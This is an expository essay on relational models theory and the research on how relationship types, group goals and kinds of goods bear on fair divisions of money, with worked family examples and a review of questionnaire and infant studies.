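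The model failed for reciprocity, the function that has most to do with returning benefits, so it is less encouraging as a guide to dividing money. If the theory is right, relationships with similar norms should also have similar patterns of moral judgment. The correlation between the two kinds of similarity was 0.50 for care, 0.69 for mating and 0.29 for hierarchy, but −0.10 for reciprocity, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. (These figures include small revisions from Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2024), in *Author Correction*, which left the conclusions unchanged.)

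Earp and colleagues suspect that "reciprocity" combined responding to each other's needs, as couples do, with repaying particular benefits, as people do in business. This would explain why romantic partners and housemates have almost the same reciprocity score even though, on Clark's account, only the housemates should keep a tally. The later version of the model uses the narrower "transaction", which seems like the right fix. But the change means that a designer shouldn't simply treat the 2021 reciprocity scores as instructions for splitting bills.

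### Asking people to compare relationships

Earp and colleagues took their functions from earlier theories. Wish, Deutsch and Kaplan (1976), in *Perceived dimensions of interpersonal relations*, instead started from people's comparisons of many relationships and worked out which differences they notice. The study used multidimensional scaling, which places items on a map so that the more different two items seem, the farther apart they are. It found four dimensions: friendly or hostile, equal or unequal, intense or superficial, and informal or task-oriented.

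Wish reported the same four dimensions in a companion paper. In that study, 87 people judged 25 relationships by rating how similar pairs of them were, picking out sets that had something in common, and scoring each relationship on scales. All three tasks pointed to a four-dimensional map, but different groups of people gave the dimensions different weights. Two brothers might therefore agree that their relationship is both intense and task-oriented, yet still quarrel about a loan because one gives more weight to the intensity.

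Almost fifty years later, Cheng, Popal and colleagues (2025) published a much larger study, *The conceptual structure of human relationships across modern and historical cultures*. They collected 30 features from 15 theories, including those of Fiske, Clark, Bugental and Wish. In an online survey, 1,065 Americans rated 159 relationships on these features, each rating only some of them. Cheng and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which replaces many overlapping ratings with a few components. Five components captured about 82% of the variation.

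| Component | One end | Other end | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | Officer and soldier | Parent and infant | 25.4% |
| Exchange | Dealer and buyer (money, goods) | Brother and sister (love, information) | 17.5% |
| Valence | Church members (friendly) | Bully and victim (hostile) | 16.6% |
| Activeness | Siblings (close) | Strangers (distant) | 15.7% |
| Equality | Pen friends (equal power) | Politician and supporter (unequal power) | 7.4% |

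The percentages describe variation in the ratings, which depends partly on what the survey asked about. Several of the 30 features concerned intimacy or formality and only a few concerned power, so the 7.4% for equality does not mean that rank matters little when people share things.

The same five components appeared among 17,686 people in 19 regions and among 229 Mosuo, a farming people in south-west China. Cheng and colleagues compared their components with the 15 older theories by testing how well each set of features predicted people's ratings of all the other features. The five components did best in 17 of the 19 regions. Fiske's features came fourth in both the United States and China, behind those of Wish and Bugental.

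This comparison is a little unfair to Fiske. Cheng and colleagues derived their components from the same pool of features on which the theories were compared, and the survey reduces Fiske's models to rating scales, leaving out the rules about which comparisons make sense. (Whether questionnaires about the four models support having exactly four is a separate statistical question.) A theory that poorly predicts how formal a relationship seems could also still predict well how people divide a pot of money.

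A more basic problem, which Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, is that people's beliefs about relationships may differ from how they behave. They studied beliefs about relationships in general, and told participants to set aside their personal experience. To make the point, they cite a paper in which Fiske warns emotion researchers not to mistake everyday words for psychological entities. Fiske could say the same about the word "siblings", since the same siblings may share food freely, take strict turns in the front seat and sell each other their old bicycles.

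Even so, the study gives an AI system some useful warnings about the labels in a user's message. Ideas of family and romantic relationships varied least between regions, while ideas of public relationships varied more. "Neighbours" is a good example. In China the relationships that people rated most like it were informal ones, whereas in Israel and the United States more of them were formal. A request to split the cost of a fence "with my neighbour" may therefore call for different advice in different countries. (PIVOTS-Bench, a test for AI systems, scores them on dimensions of this kind.)

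The study also makes the disagreement between types and dimensions seem smaller. When 60 Americans sorted or arranged the 159 relationships in a laboratory, their groupings fell into six categories: hostile, familial, romantic, affiliative, transactional and power. Cheng and colleagues argue that such categories form where many relationships lie close together in the five-dimensional space. If so, types are a convenient summary of the dimension scores, and the practical question is how much information is lost by using them.

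### A mother who employs her son

Suppose Ruth owns a bakery and employs her son Daniel, who is 26. Here is their relationship in each of the three notations, with invented scores.

| Notation | Ruth and Daniel | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Types | Market pricing for wages, authority ranking for the rota, communal sharing at home | How strong each one is |
| Functions (−100 to +100) | Care 60, transaction 30, hierarchy 30, mating −100 | Which function governs which matter |
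| Dimensions (−1 to +1) | Formality 0, concrete exchange 0.3, friendliness 0.6, closeness 0.8, equality −0.4 | Which matters are formal, and any basis for dividing things |

With a single label, a system would have to choose between "mother and son" and "boss and employee" and lose half the relationship. The scores avoid that choice, but they can be the same for different relationships. Daniel and Ruth score 0 for formality because they are formal about his contract and informal at Sunday lunch, and two neighbours who are always mildly polite could also score 0. The list of types is cruder, but it records the contract and the lunch separately.

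Age also affects how relationships cluster. In the 2021 study, parents and young children clustered with bosses and employees, while parents and adult children clustered with siblings. Ruth and Daniel would have moved from the first cluster to the second as he grew up, and perhaps part of the way back when she hired him.

### Turning scores into shares

Now suppose Ruth and Daniel earn an extra 1,200 euros at a Christmas market. Ruth worked 30 hours and Daniel 10. Ruth needs 200 euros this month, and Daniel needs 1,000 to repair his car. Dividing the money by need would give Daniel 1,000 euros, and dividing it by hours worked would give him 300. Ruth would get more by rank, but her rank doesn't determine how much more, so let us assume she would get two thirds, leaving Daniel 400.

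A simple rule would use the function scores as weights. Care has half of the positive total, and transaction and hierarchy have a quarter each, so Daniel would receive 500 + 75 + 100 = 675 euros. Another rule would use only the strongest function, which is care, and give him the full 1,000. A third would treat the market stall as work, apply only transaction, and give him 300. All three rules use the same profile, but the highest share is more than three times the lowest.

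The weighted rule's result also depends on where the scale starts. Someone who disliked negative weights could add 100 to every score, making the scale run from 0 to 200. Care would then have a weight of 160, transaction and hierarchy 130 each, and mating 0. Daniel's share would fall from 675 euros to about 598, although nothing about the relationship had changed. In Stevens's terms, the rule treats the scores as a ratio scale, but there is little reason to think that slider ratings form one.

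The calculation also had to start from some possible ways of dividing the money. The care function suggests dividing by need, much as communal sharing does. The transaction function is less definite. Earp and colleagues associate it with both comparable returns and proportionality, so it could support either 600 euros each or 300 for Daniel and 900 for Ruth. Fiske separates these possibilities into equality matching and market pricing. His four types are therefore more informative than the four functions for this step, even though the functions may describe the relationship better.

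The five dimensions help even less in deciding how to divide something. Equality in Cheng and colleagues' sense concerns power, and two partners with equal power may have invested very different sums. Exchange concerns what people give each other, whether money or affection, and not how much they give. An assistant might infer from a relationship's formality that it should suggest a written agreement, but not which terms to put in it.

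A defender of scores could reply that nobody has to invent the rule, because a statistical model could learn it. A designer could collect many cases in which people divided something, score the relationships, and train the model to predict the divisions from the scores. I think this is the best argument for dimensions, because the model could then guess how godparents or former colleagues would divide something by comparing their scores with those of relationships in its training data. But the evidence so far can't supply the rule. Earp and colleagues collected judgments of wrongness, and Cheng and colleagues collected ratings of features, so neither data set contains the divisions the model would need.

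The number of pairs would be another obstacle. Three people form three pairs, but 20 bakery staff form 190, so dividing a bonus using four scores per pair would require 760 scores. Cheng and colleagues found similar dimensions for groups of three and for large groups such as rich and poor, so scores need not always be about pairs. But a shared model like "we split tips equally" is still much easier to state and check.

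Types and scores could also serve different purposes. The psychologist Ashley Thomas, in *Cognitive Representations of Social Relationships and their Developmental Origins*, proposes that even infants sort relationships into communal sharing, authority ranking or equality matching, and separately estimate how strong each relationship is. An AI system could do this even if infants don't, using the type to choose the basis for the division and the strength to limit how far to apply it. Ruth and an aunt might both think that Daniel should get help because he needs it, but Ruth might pay for the whole repair while the aunt offers 100 euros.

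## The view that the relationship alone does not settle what is fair

Josip owns an olive farm, and his adult children, Elena and Marko, help with the harvest. This year he has 12,000 euros to divide between them. Elena worked 400 hours and has 2,000 euros saved. Marko worked 200 hours and has 4,000 euros saved. In their village, a son customarily gets twice as much as a daughter. Josip asks an AI assistant how to divide the money.

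| Basis for the division | Elena | Marko |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Equal final outcomes (each ends up with 9,000, savings included) | 7,000 | 5,000 |
| Equal shares | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Village custom | 4,000 | 8,000 |

Knowing how people are related does not tell an AI system which distributive norm to use. Some theorists think the norm depends on the group's goal or the kind of good being distributed. Another concern is that even if the relationship correctly predicts what everyone expects, those expectations might be unjust.

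### The goal of the group

The social psychologist Morton Deutsch argued in 1975 that the right principle depends on what a group is trying to achieve. If Josip mainly wants a bigger harvest next year, he should divide the money by contribution, because resources grow fastest when they go to the people who use them best. If he wants his children to enjoy working together, he should divide it equally, because equal shares give them equal status. If he cares most about their welfare, he should divide it according to what each of them needs.

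In *Equity, Equal Shares or Equal Final Outcomes?*, Kazemi, Eek and Gärling (2017) tested these ideas on 60 undergraduates in Sweden, 53 of them women. Each student believed they were in a group of five. Each member had 60 kronor and could pay any part of it into a joint account. If the group paid in at least 120 kronor, interest would bring the balance to 240. The experimenters then told each student that the group had succeeded and that they were now its leader. The leader had to divide the 240 kronor among the other four members and would get none of it. The other four were fictitious and had supposedly paid in 0, 20, 40 and 60 kronor.

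Before dividing the money, each leader learned that the group's long-term goal was economic productivity, harmony or social concern. The leaders also saw three possible divisions. Equity paid each member twice what they had put in, so the member who had contributed nothing got nothing. Equal shares gave everyone 60 kronor. Equal final outcomes gave members between 30 and 90 kronor, so that all four ended up with 90, including the money they had kept. The leaders could choose another division, but 52 of the 60 followed one of these exactly.

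| Goal (20 leaders each) | Equity | Equal shares | Equal final outcomes | None exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 9 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Harmony | 3 | 1 | 14 | 2 |
| Social concern | 2 | 7 | 10 | 1 |

The goal clearly made a difference, and the productivity goal favoured equity, as Deutsch would expect. He would also expect the harmony goal to favour equal shares, but only one leader in that group chose them. This may be because equal shares would have left the member who paid in nothing with 120 kronor and the member who paid in everything with 60, which seems unlikely to keep people on good terms.

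The motives of the leaders who chose equal final outcomes are less clear. All the members had started with 60 kronor, so this division returned each person's contribution and then split the interest equally, at 30 kronor each. Some leaders may have wanted to help the members who had least left. Others may have thought that people should get their money back before anyone shares a profit. Josip can't treat these two motives as the same, because his children's savings have nothing to do with the harvest. The experiment therefore gives him little reason to pay Elena 7,000 euros to even out their wealth.

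The wording of the goals may also have contributed to the result. Leaders with the productivity goal read that the emphasis was on "measuring achievements with precision", which is close to an instruction to pay by contribution. Real groups also rarely have just one goal. Deutsch later wrote that all three goals matter in a social system and are hard to keep in balance. Josip, for example, presumably wants a good harvest, children who get on, and enough money for both of them.

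### The kind of good

The political philosopher Michael Walzer argues in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that how a good should be divided depends on what kind of good it is and what it means to the people sharing it. Suppose Josip's harvest also yields 60 litres of oil for his children's kitchens, and the farm wins a medal at a regional fair. If Elena cooks for five people and Marko only for himself, she might reasonably take most of the oil. Cooking for more people would not give her a claim to the medal, which is for whoever made the winning oil. The fair division differs between the oil and the medal, although Elena and Marko are brother and sister in both cases.

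David Miller, in *Needs-Based Justice*, divides goods into those that only meet needs, such as wheelchairs, those unrelated to need, such as prizes, and those that meet needs but are also valuable beyond that, such as food and money. Josip's 12,000 euros belong in the third group, where Walzer's approach helps least. Even in the clearer cases, people don't always go by need alone. In an experiment Miller describes, people dividing medicine wanted to give some weight to how much each recipient had contributed to a task, although this meant giving medicine to someone who couldn't use it while another person went without.

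People may also divide the same good differently depending on why the recipients want it. In a 1984 study by Yaari and Bar-Hillel, which Miller also describes, people divided grapefruit and avocados between two recipients. When told how much vitamin each recipient could get from the fruit, the great majority chose the division that gave both the same amount of vitamin. When the same numbers described pleasure instead, the most popular division was the one with the most total pleasure, even though one recipient got twice as much as the other.

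Who provides a good can also affect which principle people think is fair. Kazemi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people thought equity fairer than equality in private child care, but equality fairer when the municipality provided it. This counts against the view that the good alone selects the principle. It fits Fiske's view fairly well, since a customer and a citizen stand in different relationships to whoever looks after their children. But Rai and Fiske cite a study that supports Walzer, in which people favoured equal bonuses for all of a company's employees less when the bonus was money than when it was food or holiday time.

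### Miller's three kinds of relationship

Miller's own theory is much closer to Fiske's. In *Principles of Social Justice* (1999), he connects each principle of justice to a form of human association, and Siyang Liu's doctoral thesis on Miller sets out the three pairs. Members of a solidaristic community, such as a family, share an identity, and each should help meet the others' needs as far as they can. In an instrumental association, people cooperate for their own purposes, and each deserves a return equivalent to their contribution. Citizens of a state are equals, so they should all have the same rights and liberties.

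Need matches the norm of communal sharing, and desert matches that of market pricing. Citizenship fits equality matching less closely, because citizens can have equal status without taking turns or returning each other's favours. Authority ranking has no counterpart on Miller's list. Fiske wants to explain how people do divide things, which many do by rank, while Miller wants to know what justice requires. None of Miller's principles would give Marko more on the ground that sons rank above daughters.

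Miller (2002), in *Two Ways to Think About Justice*, calls his position contextualism, the view that different principles apply in different contexts and that there is no master principle. But an assistant couldn't choose a principle just by identifying the context. Elena and Marko are relatives, workers on the same farm and fellow citizens, and Miller accepts that these contexts overlap. He also denies that a relationship logically entails a principle, and says only that some principles fit it.

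The philosopher Thomas Schramme takes this to mean that a relationship rules out some principles and leaves people to choose among the rest. His interpretation appears in *Who cares what the people think?* (Baderin, Busen and colleagues, 2018), an exchange between Miller and four critics. On this reading, siblings who work together could reasonably consider need, hours worked or equal shares. The relationship would narrow Josip's options, but he and his children would still have to pick one.

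It is also unclear whether sharing by need among people who are close counts as justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* notes that David Hume thought justice had no place in close personal relationships, and that philosophers still disagree about this. Miller reports a small 1983 experiment in which only some participants were asked to divide resources *justly*. That prompt made people give more weight to need between superficial acquaintances, but less between close friends. Perhaps friends share by need partly out of generosity, and hold some of it back when asked to be just. If so, "What would be fair?" and "What should we do?" may have different answers in Josip's family, and an assistant should notice which one he asked.

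### Rivals to the four models, or clues?

Fiske could accept nearly all of this. His implementation rules can refer to goals and goods. A family might, for example, use market pricing for the harvest money and communal sharing for the kitchen oil. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that the goals in their study may have changed how the leaders saw the group. They connect social concern with communal sharing, productivity with market pricing, and harmony with equality matching. On this view, if Josip says he wants to reward hard work, he gives the assistant a clue about which relational model he is using.

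Some features of a good may create the relationship. Rai and Fiske describe experiments by Heyman and Ariely in which people who were offered a little money for a task put in less effort than people who were offered nothing. Heyman and Ariely thought that mentioning money had turned a favour into a transaction. Receiving a benefit also seems to make a relationship feel more communal. In *Gratitude Depends on the Relational Model of Communal Sharing*, Simão and Seibt (2014) found that students who received a benefit from an unknown fellow student, with no opportunity to repay it, saw more communal sharing between themselves and that student. So how Josip hands over the money may affect his relationship with Elena. She could expect something different next year if the money came in an envelope at Christmas than if the same sum came with a payslip.

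If the theory absorbs every goal and good in this way, it can become circular. Suppose Josip pays by the hour, and a follower of Fiske concludes that the family must have been using market pricing. That may be true, but it would not have helped an assistant that had to suggest a division beforehand. To identify the relational model, the assistant needs evidence other than the division itself.

Researchers could test whether goals affect how people divide money only by changing how they see the relationship. Simão and Seibt measured the models with a questionnaire that asked, for example, how far "What's mine is yours" was true of a relationship. Kazemi and colleagues could have given their leaders a similar questionnaire before they divided the money. If goals work only through the perceived relationship, knowing the goal should not improve a prediction that already uses the leaders' answers.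 If it does improve the prediction, goals are at least partly a rival explanation. The existing results fit both possibilities.

For a single decision, the assistant can leave this open and ask Josip what he wants the money to achieve. But it shouldn't rely on goals alone. None of Deutsch's three goals leads to a division by rank, and Kazemi and colleagues name no goal for authority ranking when they match goals to models. An assistant that knew only about productivity, harmony and welfare could not explain why the neighbours expect Marko to get 8,000 euros.

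### When people expect an unjust share

Suppose the assistant does know the custom and correctly predicts that the village will expect Marko to get 8,000 euros and Elena 4,000. It doesn't follow that the assistant should recommend this split, which would give Marko 40 euros for each hour he worked and Elena 10.

Rai and Fiske may seem to imply that the relationship does settle what is fair. In its strongest form, their approach holds that the moral status of an action cannot be determined independently of the relationships in which it takes place. This is plausible as psychology. If the village sees brothers and sisters as ranked, an equal split would strike the neighbours as wrong, just as the custom strikes many outsiders as wrong. But "moral status" could mean what people judge to be right or what is right, and the two are easy to confuse. Rai and Fiske write that, for the communities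 in which honour killing occurs, it is "quintessentially moral". They may mean only that those communities approve of it, which is a description of a belief. But if they mean that approval makes it right there, then Elena's smaller share would also be right, as long as enough of her neighbours approved.

Rai and Fiske reject this second reading. They say that people may and should assess which moral motives best promote health, well-being and peace, and should work to change practices they cannot condone. That is a good answer to the charge of endorsement, but health, well-being and peace aren't part of any of the four models, so Rai and Fiske have brought in an outside standard to judge between the models.

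They do allow for wrongdoing within a relationship. Where everyone agrees on the model, someone who breaks it out of self-interest commits a genuine violation and cannot excuse it afterwards by appealing to a different motive. If Josip's family had always paid by the hour, he couldn't withhold some of Elena's pay and then justify it by saying that sons rank higher. This rule protects Elena only against her father breaking the accepted norm, not against the norm itself.

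People also do not always agree on which model applies. Rai and Fiske cite a study of unrest in a company where White men, African Americans and women applied different relational models and so argued for three different bases for promotion. Elena may think of the harvest as work and expect 8,000 euros, while Marko and most of the village think of it as a family matter in which sons come first. If the assistant adopted the most common expectation, it would take Marko's side without saying so.

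Miller faces a similar difficulty, because he builds his theory of justice partly from what ordinary people believe. Critics have accused him of conventionalism, the view that whatever people agree on is just. He replies that he corrects popular beliefs for factual errors, bad inferences and self-interest before relying on them. Suppose Josip supports the custom because he assumes that a daughter has a husband to provide for her. If Elena is single, he ought to change his mind once someone points this out.

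Alice Baderin, one of the critics in the exchange with Miller, gives reasons to doubt that he would. In a British study, people objected to inheritance tax because it takes money from those who have worked hard for it. When somebody pointed out that the heirs hadn't earned the money, they kept objecting but appealed to what families deserve instead. Josip might likewise drop the argument about husbands and find another reason for 8,000 euros. Another critic, Andreas Busen, warns that a society's dominant norms may result from unequal power, ideology or the exclusion of some groups. The village custom may well be such a norm. If only men have ever decided who gets the farm money, their agreement is poor evidence that the rule is fair to women.

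Still, Miller has good reasons not to ignore what people think. Principles are meant to guide action, so they must be ones that people could come to accept. Experts also have biases. Miller cites a 1999 survey of American academics in which 80% of philosophers described themselves as liberal, compared with 18% of the general public. The people who design an AI assistant could have similar biases. If they disregarded every local norm they disliked, Josip would get their customs instead of his own.

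### Using the custom without endorsing it

The most modest solution is to use the four models only to predict what people expect. The assistant would tell Josip that most families in his village would give Marko 8,000 euros, and that a different division might surprise the neighbours. This would give Josip useful information without calling the custom fair. But Josip asked what he *should* do, and if he hears only about the custom, he will probably take it as advice. Telling every family what the others were going to do may also strengthen the custom, because each would have one more reason to follow it. And if Josip has authorised the system to transfer the money, a prediction isn't enough, because the system has to decide how much to send to each account.

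The assistant could instead give weight to the norm only if both children accept the relationship behind it. This fits Fiske's requirement that people see a ranking as legitimate. Legitimacy seems to matter even to those at the top. Rai and Fiske describe an experiment in which people primed to feel powerful judged their own imagined offences, such as stealing a bicycle, more leniently than other people's. The difference disappeared when they believed their power was illegitimate.

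Acceptance is hard to establish, however. The assistant hears only from Josip, and Elena might agree because she would otherwise lose her place on the farm, or because she has never seen a family do anything else. John Stuart Mill, whom Schramme compares with Miller, excluded preferences that people form under extremely bad living conditions, and a less extreme version of that worry applies here. Elena's agreement would mean more if she still gave it after seeing the hourly rates, and could refuse without being worse off. The assistant can't arrange this, but it can suggest that Josip show her the figures and ask her before he decides.

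A stronger safeguard is to set limits that no relationship may override. One such limit might be that nobody gets less merely because of their sex. It would protect Elena even if she had learned to accept the custom. Miller's theory allows such limits because, as Liu explains, citizens' equal status constrains how families and businesses distribute things but does not determine the shares. In Josip's case, the limit rules out the bottom row of the table. The other three rows give Elena between 6,000 and 8,000 euros, and the family can choose among them by considering their relationship, their goals and what the money is for.

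Someone has to choose the limits, though. In the exchange with Miller, Schramme distinguishes formal checks, which concern how people came to hold a belief, from substantive checks, which concern what they believe. Asking whether Elena agreed freely is a formal check, while ruling out smaller shares for daughters is a substantive one. Whoever imposes a substantive check has decided part of what is fair before hearing from the family. The assistant probably can't avoid this unless it is willing to help with any custom. But it is a reason to have few limits and to state them openly, so that Josip can tell which part of the answer comes from his family's situation and which from the assistant's designers.

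How strict the limits should be may depend on the relationship. If the 12,000 euros are a gift, many people would say that Josip may be as generous as he likes to either child, even if they think he is being unkind. If the money is pay, giving a woman 10 euros an hour and a man 40 for the same work because of their sex is discrimination that many countries prohibit. Josip may never have had to say whether the money is a gift or pay, so the assistant would have to ask.

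## Do people classify relationships and divide things as the four models predict?

An AI system that uses Fiske's four models to divide money relies on the assumptions that people sort their relationships into those four types and that they divide things differently depending on the type. Either assumption could be true without the other. Someone might think of a neighbour and a colleague as the same sort of acquaintance and still split a taxi fare differently with each, and people might give more to friends than to strangers without having four types in mind. Psychologists have studied how people sort their relationships much more than how they divide things.

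### Calling people by the wrong name

In seven studies that Fiske summarised in 1992, he and two colleagues found that people tended to confuse two people with whom they had the same basic kind of relationship, as when a father calls his younger son by the elder son's name. Such slips are a clue to how people keep track of others. In two of the studies, people had called someone familiar by the wrong name. In another they had misremembered who was with them on some occasion, and in another they had done something to the wrong person. The last three studies covered all these errors. Some families also called their pets by their children's names, according to the *Los Angeles Times* (1991).

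People tended to confuse others of the same age, sex or race, but the kind of relationship still made a difference after Fiske and his colleagues allowed for these similarities. Otherwise, slips between two sons might be explained without any relational models, because the sons are also the same sex, often close in age and usually in the same home. How recently people had met, how often they met and how alike their names sounded had only small effects.

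Fiske then repeated the work with Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Vai speakers living in the United States (the Vai are from Liberia and Sierra Leone). Few of them spoke English well or took much part in American life. Fiske (1993) reports in *Social Errors in 4 Cultures* that all four groups made the same kind of substitution, and that the effect was strongest among those who had adapted least to American culture. This counts against the idea that they had learned the four categories from Americans.

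Everyday categories could still explain many of the mistakes people make with names. In a later survey, which the researchers described in Quartz's *Psychology suggests that when someone calls you the wrong name, it's because they love you*, over 1,700 people answered questions about such mistakes. They often called a relative by another relative's name and a friend by another friend's name. The categories "family" and "friend" are enough to explain that pattern, and neither is one of Fiske's models. His own studies are better evidence for the models, because he checked whether people were simply confusing those they called by the same term, such as "cousin", and found that the models' effect was generally independent of shared terms.

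The slips are also errors of memory, not judgments about fairness. A woman who keeps mixing up two colleagues may take turns buying coffee with one but always let the other pay, because he earns three times as much.

### Separate types or points on a scale

Fiske holds that the models are separate types with nothing in between. To test this, he and the psychologist Nick Haslam asked Americans to rate how similar their relationships with 20 acquaintances were to one another, and later to sort another 20 acquaintances into groups of their own choosing. The most common similarity rating was zero, "not at all similar".

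Separate types would produce this pattern. Twenty acquaintances make 190 pairs. If the acquaintances fell evenly into four types, 40 pairs would be of the same type and 150 of different types, so most ratings should be low. But ten types would produce even more low ratings, because only 10 of the 190 pairs would match. The zeros are therefore evidence that relationships fall into separate types, but not that there are four types.

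The groups people made are more informative about the number of relationship types. Fiske's models matched these groups better than Clark and Mills's distinction between communal and exchange relationships did. Two other theories, one about role expectations and one about the kinds of resources people exchange, predicted the groups about as well as Fiske's. In a separate memory task, many people recalled their acquaintances in clusters that followed the four models more closely than gender, race or age.

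Haslam (1994), in *Categories of social relationship*, tested the types with taxometric analysis, a set of statistical methods for deciding whether differences are gradual, like those in height, or mark off separate groups, like those between most biological species. The analysis favoured separate groups for Fiske's models, although real relationships seemed to combine them. Haslam (1994), in *Mental Representation of Social Relationships*, also asked people how typical various imaginary relationships were. Separate types predicted their answers better than gradual dimensions of communality and authority did. That test used only two of the four models, so it leaves open whether equality matching and market pricing are separate types.

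Haslam's later work gives a reason for caution about the method. Haslam, Holland and Kuppens (2012), in *Categories versus dimensions in personality and psychopathology*, reviewed 311 taxometric results and found that 38.9% favoured categories, but that such results were much rarer in recent research. In 2020, Kuppens, Haslam and colleagues reviewed 317 results from studies that compared real data with simulated categorical and dimensional data, and found that they favoured dimensions five times as often as categories. These reviews cover personality and mental illness, where gradual differences may be more common than they are among relationships. Still, the 1994 analyses come from the period when studies found categories more often, and researchers ought to repeat them with the newer methods.

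### The questionnaire and its missing items

Haslam and Fiske also wrote the Modes of Relationships Questionnaire, which has 33 statements, eight or nine for each model. One statement for authority ranking is "One of you is entitled to more than the other", and one for equality matching is "If you have work to do, you usually split it evenly". Participants usually list 40 people they know and rate their relationships with a random selection of them, so that they don't describe only the relationships that come to mind first.

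If the four models are real, the answers should form four sets, with stronger correlations within each set than between sets. For example, agreement that a friend gives without expecting a return should predict agreement with the other communal statements better than agreement with the rest. Factor analysis tests for this pattern. Researchers often consider the fit good if the comparative fit index (CFI) is at least 0.95 and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which measures misfit, is no more than 0.06.

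For two decades, the four relational models fit the data poorly. *Relational models theory: Validation and replication for four fundamental relationships* (Zakharin and Bates, 2023) reviews the earlier attempts to test that fit and reports several new ones with British participants.

| Sample | Statements used | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haslam and Fiske, 42 people | 33 | not given | 0.243 |
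| Brito and colleagues, 63 Portuguese | 33 | not given | 0.092 |
| Vodosek, 465 Americans | 22 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Zakharin and Bates, 347 British | 33 | 0.738 | 0.08 |
| Zakharin and Bates, 135 British | 12 | 0.902 | 0.086 |
| Zakharin and Bates, 617 British | 20, plus a general factor | 0.956 | 0.044 |
| Zakharin and Bates, 615 British | 20, plus a general factor | 0.955 | 0.043 |

The samples and the statements were both part of the problem. Forty-two people are too few for a questionnaire of this length, and Vodosek had asked about an ideal working group rather than actual relationships. In the sample of 347, the answers seemed to need four factors, but eight of the 33 statements matched another model more closely than the one they were meant for. Zakharin and Bates kept the 12 best statements, which fitted fairly well at first but not when they were tested on new people.

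Zakharin and Bates needed three changes to get a version that worked. They used a program to remove the worst statements one at a time until five remained for each relational model, added a general factor that affects all the answers, and allowed an extra link between communal sharing and equality matching. They developed this version on one relationship from each of 617 people, checked it on four other relationships from the same people, and then applied it unchanged to 615 new people. It still fit, so it is unlikely that they had tailored it to one set of answers.

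This is fairly strong evidence that the statements form four groups, but weaker evidence that four kinds of relationship exist, because Haslam and Fiske wrote the statements with four models in mind. A questionnaire with no statements about a fifth model cannot reveal one, as Zakharin and Bates acknowledge. The original statements also covered eight areas of life, including the use of resources, work and decision-making. Five statements per model can cover at most five of these, so the questionnaire that fits better is also narrower.

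Ratings of communal sharing and equality matching tend to rise together, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use them to decide how to divide money. In the two large British samples the correlation between them was 0.80 or more, compared with 0.60 in Haslam and Fiske's original study, so people who saw a relationship as strongly communal usually saw it as strongly equal too. The two models do seem to be distinct, because merging them made the fit worse. But communal sharing means dividing by need and equality matching means dividing equally, so a high score on both doesn't show which rule to use. The equality matching statements had also caused trouble in an earlier study of 99 Ukrainian metalworkers, where researchers obtained a good fit only after leaving that model out, because the answers to its statements were too inconsistent.

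The general factor, which goes with high scores on every model except authority ranking, is harder to interpret. Zakharin and Bates contacted 447 of the participants again to investigate it. It was unrelated to authoritarian attitudes or to a wish to look good. The type of relationship explained 6.2% of it, and close friends scored highest, so Zakharin and Bates suggest that it partly reflects closeness. That explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because close family scored no higher than colleagues.

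In the follow-up, people's relationships with their employees scored much higher on the general factor than their relationships with their managers, although these are the same kind of relationship seen from opposite ends. Zakharin and Bates think managers may feel a fatherly responsibility for their staff. If so, a manager who asks an AI assistant how to share out a bonus may describe a warmer relationship than the staff would.

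### What infants expect

Thomas proposes that infants already recognise three of the four types. This is important because infants have had less time than adults to learn the types from their culture. The evidence comes mostly from where infants look and for how long, since they tend to look longer at events that surprise them.

The evidence for communal sharing is good. In one experiment, a puppet and a woman ate from the same orange slice, and then the puppet played ball with another woman. When the puppet became upset, infants of eight to ten months looked first and longest at the woman who had shared the orange, as if they expected her to respond. They did not expect her to comfort an unfamiliar character, so they had learned about her relationship with the puppet rather than how kind she was.

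To study rank, researchers showed Hungarian infants one character giving way to another over an object. By 15 months, infants expected the same character to give way again over territory, but did not expect the winner to beat a newcomer. At 17 months, American toddlers also expected the winner of a conflict to receive more when someone shared things out. Children in their second year therefore seem to link rank to how things are divided.

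Equality matching has the least support. Infants as young as four months expect someone to divide things equally between two recipients, but that expectation is about one distribution, not an ongoing relationship. Some experiments come closer to testing expectations about a relationship. When one character gave an object to a second character, and a third took an object from the second, infants expected the second character to give something to the first rather than to the third. As Thomas says, nobody has yet shown that infants expect an even balance to last over time or to carry over from, say, sharing toys to taking turns.

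Thomas leaves out market pricing, which fits Fiske's prediction that children begin to use it last. But Thomas also doubts that it needs to be a separate model. If one neighbour mows the other's lawn in summer and the other clears the snow in winter, they are comparing different services by some common measure of value, which should make the exchange market pricing. Yet the relationship feels like equality matching. If Thomas is right, equality matching and market pricing are a single model of balanced exchange and differ only in how people calculate the balance.

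The arithmetic matters when somebody asks for a sum of money, because a system given only the information that Ana was in a "balanced" relationship could not choose between her 400 euros under equality matching and her 720 under market pricing.

In some of the experiments that Thomas reviews, young children even seem to use market pricing. Toddlers of 21 months watched two characters who had been asked to clear up toys. When both helped, the toddlers expected equal rewards, and when only one helped, they expected that one to get more, which resembles a norm of reward by contribution. But they may expect more reward for more work without expecting twice as much for twice the work, so the result is compatible with either view. Researchers could test this by having one character put away six toys and the other three, then checking whether children find rewards of six and three biscuits less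 surprising than eight and one.

### Which contexts go with which models

A user is more likely to mention "my housemate" than "equality matching", so an AI system needs an estimate of how reliably words like "housemate" indicate a relational model.

While preparing an experiment for *Wrongness in different relationships*, Simpson, Laham and Fiske (2016) gave 51 people descriptions of the four models and asked which one, if any, fitted each of seven relationships. For siblings, 70% chose communal sharing; for a student and a professor, 90% chose authority ranking; for housemates, 86% chose equality matching; and for a customer and a salesperson, 86% chose market pricing. Picking at random from the four models and "none" would give each option 20%, so there was a lot of agreement.

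These are the most favorable cases, however, because Simpson and colleagues wanted clear examples and dropped three relationships that gave more mixed results: parent and child, spouses, and colleagues. People often share money in all three. Some participants also chose two models for a relationship, and Simpson and colleagues counted both, so fewer than 70% may have thought that siblings were *only* communal. The participants were also judging siblings in general, so someone estranged from her brother might still classify siblings as communal but never lend him money.

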